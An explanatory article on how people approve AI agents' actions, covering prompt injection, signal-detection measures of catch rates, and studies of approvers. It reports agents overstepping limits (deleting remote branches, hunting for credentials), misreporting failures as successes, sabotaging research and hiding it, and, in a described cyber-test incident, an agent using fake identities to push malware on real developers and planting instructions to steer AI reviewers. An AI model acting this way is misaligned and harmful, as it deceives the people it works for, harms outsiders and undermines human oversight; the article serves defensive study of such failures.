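# Training people to resist manipulation when they approve AI agents' actions

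## What does a person approve when an AI agent asks permission, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. It can run commands on a computer, edit and send files, book travel or spend money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents ask a person to allow or refuse an action before taking it. That person is the approver, and the approval request is the message describing the action to be allowed or refused. The approver is usually the agent's user and often has other work to do.

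Asking permission protects people only if approvers refuse harmful requests, and often they don't. The programmer Willison reported that in an August 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Whether training could raise that percentage depends partly on what approvers see when they decide.

### From instruction to execution

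*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only. The agent reads the invoices and some notes from vendors, and writes a file called report.csv. To send the file, it produces a tool call, which is a structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs. In this case, the inputs are the attachment and the recipient.

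A tool call does nothing until the software around the model runs it. The software can also block the call or hold it for a person's approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes the approval process. Instead of running the tool, the software records an interruption and returns the pending call with the saved state of the task. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same run continues from where it stopped. The decision doesn't have to be immediate, because a developer can store the saved state and resume the run later.

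The approver sees a short request. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows one with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a question about whether to proceed. The approver can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again about commands of that form. Some requests also offer a switch to "auto mode", in which an automated checker reviews actions in the person's place. If the approver says yes, the command runs. If they say no without comment, the agent normally stops. If they add a comment to the no, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working.

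So the approver judges a piece of text, while the computer carries out an action, and the two can come apart at several points.

The description an agent writes for a tool call could mislead the person approving it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company withholds these descriptions, and everything else the agent writes in its own words, from its automated checker so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. A human approver still sees the description.

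A command or tool name can also mislead, even when the software displays it exactly. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines as its tests. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description match its effects. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires applications to distrust a tool's annotations about its behaviour unless they come from a trusted server.

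In the invoice example, though, every item on the screen is accurate. The tool is permitted, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name is unremarkable. But the agent followed an attacker's instructions in a vendor note and copied raw invoice rows into report.csv, so sending the file breaks the user's rule. This is probably the most awkward gap for anyone hoping to train approvers, because the evidence lies several steps before the request, and reading the request more carefully would not reveal the problem.

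Even when a user's decision is sound, the software can execute a different action from the one they approved, as work cited by Hossain and colleagues shows. Their own design checks again if the inputs change after review. An approval can also cover more than one action. When someone chooses "don't ask again" for `npm test`, Claude Code usually saves that choice as a rule and applies it in later sessions on the same project.

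Some actions never produce a permission request. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set the relevant permission to "Needs approval". Letting the model decide when to ask is not reliable either. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared models judging a described action with the same models carrying out the task. The models asked the user far less often when carrying out the task, even though they always had a way to ask. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to read, whereas in Claude Code the software enforces the permission rules whatever the model does. Training people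 can help only with the actions that a mechanism like this puts in front of them.

### Where harmful requests come from

The attack in the invoice example is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a document, redirect the agent. Agents are vulnerable because their language model receives both the user's instructions and a document's contents as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

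Social engineering, the older, human counterpart to prompt injection, means getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving or pressuring them. *Many phish in the 𝒞* describes it as exploiting the emotional and intuitive side of decision making. An attack on an approver can use both, with the injection redirecting the agent and the resulting request persuading the person. The invoice attack needs hardly any persuasion because the request already looks routine.

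An agent can also mislead people when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe transcripts from a simulated AI laboratory in which models sabotaged research they objected to. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced values that the experiment depended on with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only after being questioned directly. An approver who relied on the agent's account would have been misinformed.

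Many false accounts have more ordinary causes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed users' reports of failures and found that the agent had misstated what it did in 679 of them, about a tenth. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. Such reports can't establish whether anything resembling intent lay behind the error. Intent makes little difference to the approver at the moment of decision, because the remedy either way is a record of events that does not come from the agent. Hossain and colleagues build their interface on such a record.

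Then there is overreach, an agent action that goes beyond the task it was given. Prompt injection can cause overreach, but agents also do it unprompted and without hiding anything. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "boundary violation" for an agent that does more than the user understood they had delegated. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent issued a delete command for branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.
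- A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job on a computing cluster whose name looked closest. It could have belonged to somebody else.
- An agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching the system for other credentials.

The company distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes too far in pursuing it, from honest mistakes, such as assuming that a shared resource is private. It tuned the auto mode checker to these two because its own testing had produced specific examples of them. Requests to take such actions can be candid, so an approver who has learned to look for signs of trickery may find none and say yes without considering the more useful question of whether anyone had asked for the action.

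An approver often can't tell from the request alone whether it results from an attack, a misleading agent or an overeager one. They don't need to know, because refusing is the right answer in all three cases.

### How approvers differ from the targets of phishing

Companies already train staff to resist phishing, a kind of social engineering. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* defines a phishing email as a seemingly authentic message that induces the recipient to open a malicious link or attachment. Giving similar training to people who approve AI agents' actions seems natural, because in both cases a busy person reads a short message and can do damage with one wrong click. The two situations are only partly alike, however.

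But much anti-phishing advice starts from an unexpected message from a stranger, and the approver gets no such cue because they delegated the task and are waiting for the result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make this their main contrast with phishing in *Are You Sure?*, which reports an experiment with 303 participants on deception through compromised agents. As they put it, the user's question shifts from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The deception is also less direct. The attacker fools the agent first, and the request then reaches the user from a helper they chose, whereas a phisher has to fool the recipient directly. The user may never see the attacker's own words.

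Other differences make the approver's task harder. Ignoring a suspicious email usually does no harm, but ignoring an approval request delays the approver's own work. Approvers may also see many similar requests, nearly all harmless, which can lead to habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. Because the requests come from an automated system, approvers may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept such a system's output without enough independent checking.

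An approver who is also the user has one advantage over the recipient of a fake invoice, who may not know whether the company owes the money. The approver knows what they asked the agent to do and can compare the request with that. This would expose the branch deletion and the search for credentials, but it would expose the invoice leak only if the screen also showed where the contents of report.csv came from.

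### Measuring how well someone approves

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that an approver refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful.

Approval rates and catch rates are easy to misread without all three. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect approver would accept 99%. A high catch rate doesn't prove skill either, since a person who refused every request would catch all the harmful ones.

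Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates skill from general readiness to refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. Suppose that every request leaves the approver with some amount of suspicion. Harmful requests produce more of it on average, but both kinds vary, so their bell curves overlap. The approver refuses whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. With the formulas that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to AI models deciding whether to act, and counting a refusal as the positive response, the approver's sensitivity $d'$ and threshold $c$ are

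$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false refusal rate})$$

$$c = -\frac{z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false refusal rate})}{2}$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so $z(50\%)$ is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so $z(84\%)$ is about 1, and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves, and an approver with a $d'$ of 0 is guessing. A positive $c$ means the approver refuses only when very suspicious, and a negative $c$ means a little suspicion is enough. The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide.

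Take two invented approvers, Ruth and Omar, who each answer 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 80% |
| False refusal rate | 10% | 33% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Threshold $c$ | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| Harmful requests refused | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 99 of 990 | 327 of 990 |

Omar is no better than Ruth at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but stops more harm by refusing more of both. If a training course moved Ruth to Omar's rates, a trainer who measured only the catch rate would report an improvement from 50% to 80%. If Ruth had instead reached 80% while still refusing only 10% of harmless requests, $d'$ would have risen to 2.12, and the course would have taught Ruth to tell the two apart better.

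*Re-examining the bad news game* tested Indian participants before and after they played a game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation, and found no significant improvement in their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. An earlier reanalysis of such studies found that players became more sceptical of headlines in general. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, Canfield et al. (2016) found that participants behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because their ability to detect phishing was limited.

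Language models that check other models' work can show the same pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five such models recommendations with increasingly detailed accounts of how thoroughly an assistant had checked. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct answers that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

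Sensitivity also depends on what the approver can see. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the leaking report.csv from a clean one, nobody's $d'$ for that pair of requests can exceed 0. Hossain and colleagues compared a plain approval prompt with an interface that also showed the user's original restriction and the file's history. With the plain prompt, people caught 45% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 8.3% of safe ones. With the fuller interface, they caught 75.8% and wrongly refused 14.2%. These pooled rates give a $d'$ of about 1.26 for the plain prompt and 1.77 for the fuller interface, and a $c$ of about 0.75 and 0.19, so people using the fuller interface discriminated better and were also readier to refuse. The figures are rough because each interface was tested with 20 people, and half of the requests were harmful, which is unlikely in ordinary use.

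Small tests also cause a technical problem. An approver who refuses all four harmful requests in a test has a catch rate of 100%, and $z(100\%)$ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number refused and one to the total. Four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. One different decision would still change the score a lot, so a single short test gives little information about an individual.

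None of this settles whether Ruth or Omar has the better threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the rule for that, which depends on prevalence and on what each kind of error costs. Counting only the costs of errors, refusing pays once the evidence is more typical of a harmful request than of a harmless one by a factor of at least

$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{share harmless}}{\text{share harmful}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a needless refusal}}{\text{cost of a harmful approval}}$$

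With 10 harmful requests in 1,000, the first fraction is 99. Ruth's threshold is then best if approving a harmful request does about 44 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, and Omar's is best if it does about 128 times as much. Both refuse too often when a command can at worst waste a few minutes, but even Omar may be too lenient when a payment can't be reversed.

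## How can an approver be manipulated through an agent?

Manipulation can make a harmful request look like the harmless ones, which lowers the approver's sensitivity. It can also make refusing seem to have serious consequences, which raises the approver's threshold for refusing. In July 2026 an agent manipulated a real person in this way, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

### The July 2026 incident

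The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into computers. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

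Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and concluded that the machine would download malicious code from a project there. The project belonged to developers with no connection to the test. Posing as a human, Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code and emailed the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts.

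SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent, Mythos 5, used a second fake account to endorse the change and discredit the warning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and the agent was still pressing for approval when it ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

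Unlike a typical approver, this maintainer hadn't given the agent a task and was dealing with what looked like a human stranger. But they faced the same kind of decision, whether to allow a proposed action, and the messages around it were false. The decisive evidence came from someone who opened the code in an isolated environment instead of relying on those messages. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

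The test was unusual because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. The instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that this made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a product with its safeguards on.

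### What the replays found

Both organisations published investigations in October 2026. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) examines how far a failure of alignment caused the incident, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended and respect its limits. Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" during the attack, so it may have attacked them because it took them for part of the exercise. To test this, each organisation replayed the run with simulated tools and changed the information the model had.

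Anthropic's replays gave some support to that explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, a transcript showing that the developers were real made little difference. Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 5% of those replays, compared with 2% otherwise. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

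AISI's results, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), look worse than Anthropic's. AISI started its replays just as the model was about to submit the malicious code, and edited the summary of the model's earlier work to say, in up to 16 places, that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample AISI observed. When AISI added a section telling it outright not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The different starting points probably explain much of the gap from Anthropic's 13%, since the model had already settled on the attack when AISI's replays began.

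The researchers also questioned the model directly. With about four edits, it correctly answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When given the same information and told to continue its task, it attacked anyway. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same gap between answers and actions, although for three of them the gap was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. So an approver who asks an agent whether an action is harmful may get a correct answer that does not predict what the agent will do next.

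To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model exceeded 8%. The GPT-6 Astra result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Claude models rarely or never attacked, but they suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI says it can't separate that from the models' awareness of being tested. All the evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, and an agent booking travel may behave differently.

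### Forms of pressure on the approver

Approvers will mostly face milder pressure than the maintainer did, often with no attacker behind it. The useful checks all rely on evidence that does not pass through the agent.

Urgency distorts the approver's judgement of how much harm a delay would do. If a request gives a ten-minute deadline for a payment, refusing it seems harmful, and the approver may approve something they would otherwise have questioned. They can look for the deadline in a source the agent didn't write, such as a signed contract. They can also leave the task paused, which may do much less harm than the deadline suggests.

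A request might include a claim that the finance team has agreed or that another developer has reviewed the code. This borrowed authority makes it hard to judge who actually supports the action. In the AISI incident, the account used to vouch for the change belonged to the same agent that had submitted it. To check such a claim, the approver can contact the named person using details from a source they already had, such as the company directory, rather than a link or address in the request.

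A second opinion from another AI system may not be independent either. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs Anthropic examined, the agent anticipated that an AI would review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer. A reviewer that reads only the material the agent supplied can be misled by it, just as the approver can.

A plausible justification is hard to deal with because legitimate requests have one too. It leads the approver to judge whether the explanation makes sense instead of whether the task calls for the action. "I need another login to finish the job" may be true even if nobody authorised the agent to look for one. It helps to reread the original instruction and decide what it permits before reading the agent's reason. If the reason depends on a fact, the approver can look that fact up.

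The AISI replays show how convincing a bad justification can sound. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". An agent that reasons this way can give an approver a misleading reason without separately planning to mislead them.

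A reassuring summary, such as "all tests pass and only the formatting has changed", affects what the approver thinks the action contains, but the action itself may differ. The approver can check by opening the changed file or reading the test output that the software recorded. Checking matters even more after an objection. The reviewer on GitHub received an apology and an apparent correction, and only inspecting the new code could show whether the problem was gone.

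When a request omits a fact, the approver may find nothing in it to be suspicious of. They believe they know enough to decide, and rereading won't change that. The request to send report.csv, for example, left out where the file's contents had come from. A few standing questions can expose such a gap:

- What information will leave the computer, and where did it come from?
- Who will receive it?
- Can anyone undo the action?

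If the approver can't answer one of these questions from either the request or the software's own record, they have a reason to hold the action even if nothing looks wrong.

Many requests in a row can wear down an approver's attention and split one decision into pieces. Someone might approve reading a customer list, then writing a summary, then emailing an attachment, without considering whether customer data should leave the company. Seeing a list of everything approved so far in the task would prompt them to consider it. An agent may also repeat a request after it has been refused. Mythos 5 kept pressing the maintainers until it ran out of tokens, and an approver worn down by a fourth request may say yes just to end the matter. They can ask what has changed since they last said no, and if only the wording has changed, the refusal should stand.

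### When agents leave out their failures

Summaries and omissions matter even when there is no attack, because approvers often decide on the next step using the agent's account of the last one. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested how often agents present a failure as a success. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in an environment with a fault, such as a broken tool for opening files or a missing document that the agent was supposed to download.

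Many agents produced an answer as though nothing had happened instead of honestly reporting the problem. When the file would not open, Kimi K2 failed to report this in 97.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1, the best model on that task, in 27.5%. In another set of tasks, the right file would not open but one with a similar name would, and GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents wrote a file and passed it off as the downloaded one.

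Suppose an agent has done this with a contract and now asks to email its summary to a client. The recipient is correct, the attachment is the one named, and the user did ask for a summary. The approver would have to open the contract to discover that the summary doesn't match it.

Guo and colleagues define this behaviour, which they call agentic upward deception, by comparing two things:

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

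Here $g$ is the user's goal, $R_f$ is the agent's final report and $\tau$ is the full record of what it did. The function $\Phi$ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure.

That is a sensible thing to measure, but "deception" implies intent, which the formula doesn't capture. An agent that hid a broken tool on purpose would get the same score as one that simply didn't mention it. The setting can also encourage omission, since a multiple-choice answer leaves little room to report that a file wouldn't open. In the study, strict output formats made the behaviour much more frequent, and instructions aimed at reducing it had only a limited effect. The models date from 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for current agents.

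A missing sentence is not enough to show intent, which takes other evidence, such as steps taken to stop people from finding out. In the AISI incident, for example, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious change. In a replay, it also reasoned about how to disguise the code. Even so, AISI could not be certain how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

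The distinction between omission and active concealment matters most once the approver has found the problem. If the agent only left something out, asking it directly may reveal the rest, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the values it had replaced with zeros. If the agent has been hiding what it did, the approver has no more reason to trust its next answer, and it makes more sense to stop the task and use the logs to find out what happened.

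### How far experiments on persuasion carry over

None of the agents in these studies had instructions to persuade anyone. Other experiments have measured how well language models persuade when that is their goal, though mostly by trying to change people's opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States debated a topic online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those details, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human debater's.

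Moving a point or two towards the other side in a debate has no consequences. An approver also reads a few lines instead of holding a conversation, and usually knows things about the task that the agent can't persuade them to disregard. We can therefore infer little from the 81% figure about how many harmful requests people would approve.

A quiz experiment comes closer, because its questions had correct answers and money depended on them. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi et al., 2025) reports results from 1,242 people, some of whom took the quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to succeed. Quiz takers chose the answer the model argued for about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. When the model argued for wrong answers, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower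 than among people who took the quiz alone. This is decent evidence that a fluent false justification can override people's own judgement when they have no way to check it. Approvers often can check, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

Phishing experiments measure actions rather than opinions. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 participants and counted how many clicked a link. The click rate was 54% for personalised emails that an AI system produced automatically, 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for generic phishing emails sent to a control group. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) found that AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. The two studies used different people and different emails, so neither 54% nor 11% can be taken as the general success rate of AI phishing.

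Neither figure transfers to approvals. Approvers differ from phishing targets in some ways that help them and others that don't, so it isn't clear whether the figures would be too high or too low. As with phishing, good writing and relevant personal detail are probably no longer signs that a message to an approver is genuine. The experiment by Li and colleagues on compromised agents is a better guide to the actual rate.

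## How often do people catch a harmful request?

In experiments, approvers caught harmful requests between 13.6% and about 60% of the time. Anthropic found the lowest rate in the largest experiment, which was also the only one to place a single harmful request among routine ones. Li and colleagues instead measured whether people noticed an attack at all, and those given the weakest of three warnings noticed 8.6% of the time.

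### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the 13.6%. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

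The testers refused the command 143 times. With this many people, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. Anthropic's automated checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company adds that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the checker allowed. The other counts follow from these:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
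|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using people as a backstop for the automated checker would have added little. The checker stopped 937 commands and missed 116. Testers refused about 5% of those it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. A person who saw only a few requests a day might do better than the testers, who had to answer all of them.

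Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized the position of the dangerous request. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who click fastest.

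### How far the result applies to real approvers

The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a study wouldn't let them break anything. A developer connected to a live database has more reason to read the command. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is assessing them. The replacement text may also have had little to do with the agent's task, which would make it easier to spot than an agent's real mistake.

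It would help to know more about the testers and the commands. Anthropic's article calls the participants professional testers, but the chart caption reproduced in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Someone who can't read shell commands has to guess, and training them to be vigilant would help less than teaching them what the commands do. The article also doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge for themselves whether they were "clearly dangerous", as Anthropic describes them. Anthropic's own checker let 11% of them through.

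A bigger gap is the testers' false refusal rate, which Anthropic doesn't report. Without it, nobody can calculate their sensitivity. For a rough idea, suppose that testers refused harmless requests as often as Claude Code users refuse requests in general, which is about 3% of the time. Their $d'$ would then be

$$z(13.6\%) - z(3\%) \approx -1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78$$

and their threshold $c$ would be about 1.49. They could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent, but refused only when very suspicious. With the 5% catch rate from late in a session, $d'$ would fall to about 0.24, which is close to guessing. Users and testers are different people doing different work, so these values are only illustrative.

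Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the study in an announcement that auto mode would become the default on several of its paid plans, and it promotes auto mode as a way to let agents work for longer. A low score for human approvers supports that decision. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which gives some protection against bias, but the announcement leaves out much of what a reader would need to check the analysis. Willison finds it easy to believe that people who must click "OK" every few steps will stop behaving safely, as did most researchers on security warnings before AI agents existed. Willison does ask for more independent confirmation of a separate claim in the announcement, about resistance to prompt injection.

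The comparison is with people who click through requests rather than review them carefully. In its earlier engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic reported that the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. It warned that switching to auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action manually. In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

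The announcement also includes some evidence from real work. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm each one contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical. The percentages are also shares of sessions rather than requests, so they can't be converted into catch rates.

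### Attacks by a compromised agent

Li and colleagues ran their experiment on compromised agents in HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform they built for it. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios, and every scenario contained an attack. In one, an assistant that had arranged a medical appointment then booked a flight and told the airline about the user's heart surgery. In another, a travel agent inflated one company's price before recommending its rival. Other agents misreported a patient's depression score, ranked job candidates unfairly or recommended a malicious software package.

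The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They separately judged whether each participant could describe what had gone wrong.

Each participant saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a small warning beside every response, or an alert that interrupted the task and required an acknowledgement. Participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the small warning and 25.0% with the alert. Only 24% of the people who received the disclaimer noticed it. Participants correctly identified the problem in 2.7% of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Those who noticed something wrong could therefore explain it about two thirds of the time with the alert, compared with under a third with the disclaimer.

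The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. Outside the laboratory, a system would first have to detect the attack, and it would sometimes raise false alarms. Some participants may also have reported something unusual because they had just read a warning to be suspicious. HAT-Lab had no attack-free scenarios for comparison, so the results don't show whether the warnings improved people's judgement or just made them readier to answer "unsure".

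The benefit of the alert varied a lot between scenarios. In a task that involved checking cover letters, the share of people who noticed the harmful request rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. In a web search task it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel agent, and from 9.3% to 15% for an email agent. Li and colleagues think the alert helped less when checking took more work. People can quickly spot an odd word in a letter, but they have to look up a fare elsewhere to check it. That seems plausible, although the alert group probably had only about 20 people per scenario, so 15% would be about three people.

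### What the 8.6% counts

The HAT-Lab paper gives two different sets of sizes for its three warning groups. The description of the method lists 101, 103 and 99 people, assigned at random, while the results list 183, 60 and 60.

The second set fits the rest of the paper better. Its subgroups contain 119 technical professionals, the same number as in the table of participants' occupations. It also gives the published overall noticing rate of 14.1%, whereas the first set would give 17.8%.

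Judging by the second set, the 8.6% is almost certainly a share of scenarios, although the abstract calls it a share of participants. The 183 people had three scenarios each, so they had 549 chances to notice an attack, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The published rate for technical professionals in this group is 6.8%, which matches 14 out of 207 scenarios but would be an impossible 4.7 out of 69 people. Elsewhere the paper divides its participants into 85 who perceived an attack and 218 who did not. If the 85 are those who noticed at least one attack, they make up 28% of everyone tested.

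The low noticing rate holds up despite these problems. The comparison between warnings is less reliable, because if the researchers didn't assign people to groups in the balanced way they describe, the groups may have differed in something besides the warning. The gap between the disclaimer and the other two warnings is large enough that it's probably real, but the gap between 20.0% and 25.0% could easily be due to chance.

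Noticing is also different from refusing, since a participant might have noticed something odd and used the output anyway, or corrected it without thinking it worth reporting. Some of the attacks would have been hard to catch from the output alone, and others did little damage, like the one that put a foreign spelling of "university" into a cover letter. HAT-Lab therefore gives no catch rate, though a person who notices nothing is unlikely to refuse.

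### Why participants missed the attacks

From what participants said, Li and colleagues identified six patterns that left people open to deception:

- In task-focused tunnelling, people concentrate so hard on finishing the task that they have no attention left for security.
- In partial verification, they check the first few things an agent does and trust the rest if those look right.
- In utility override, they see a risk but accept it because the agent is so useful.
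- In transparency preference, they take a security warning as a sign of a well-made system and trust it more.
- In algorithmic adherence, they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- In vigilance degradation, they check less after a run of good experiences.

An approver could fall into several of these at once. Someone who has watched an agent fix ten bugs might check the first two file edits, find them correct and approve a command that uploads the whole project.

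The patterns are useful descriptions, but the evidence for them is thin. The paper illustrates each one with a quotation and doesn't count how many participants showed it. It also claims that the patterns build on one another in a predictable sequence, in which people enjoy the agent's usefulness, then check less, then give up judgement altogether. Comments from different people can't establish a sequence within one person, and a 40-minute session leaves little time for such a sequence to develop.

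Another study gives some support for tunnelling. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Hossain and colleagues describe the results as mixed because overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

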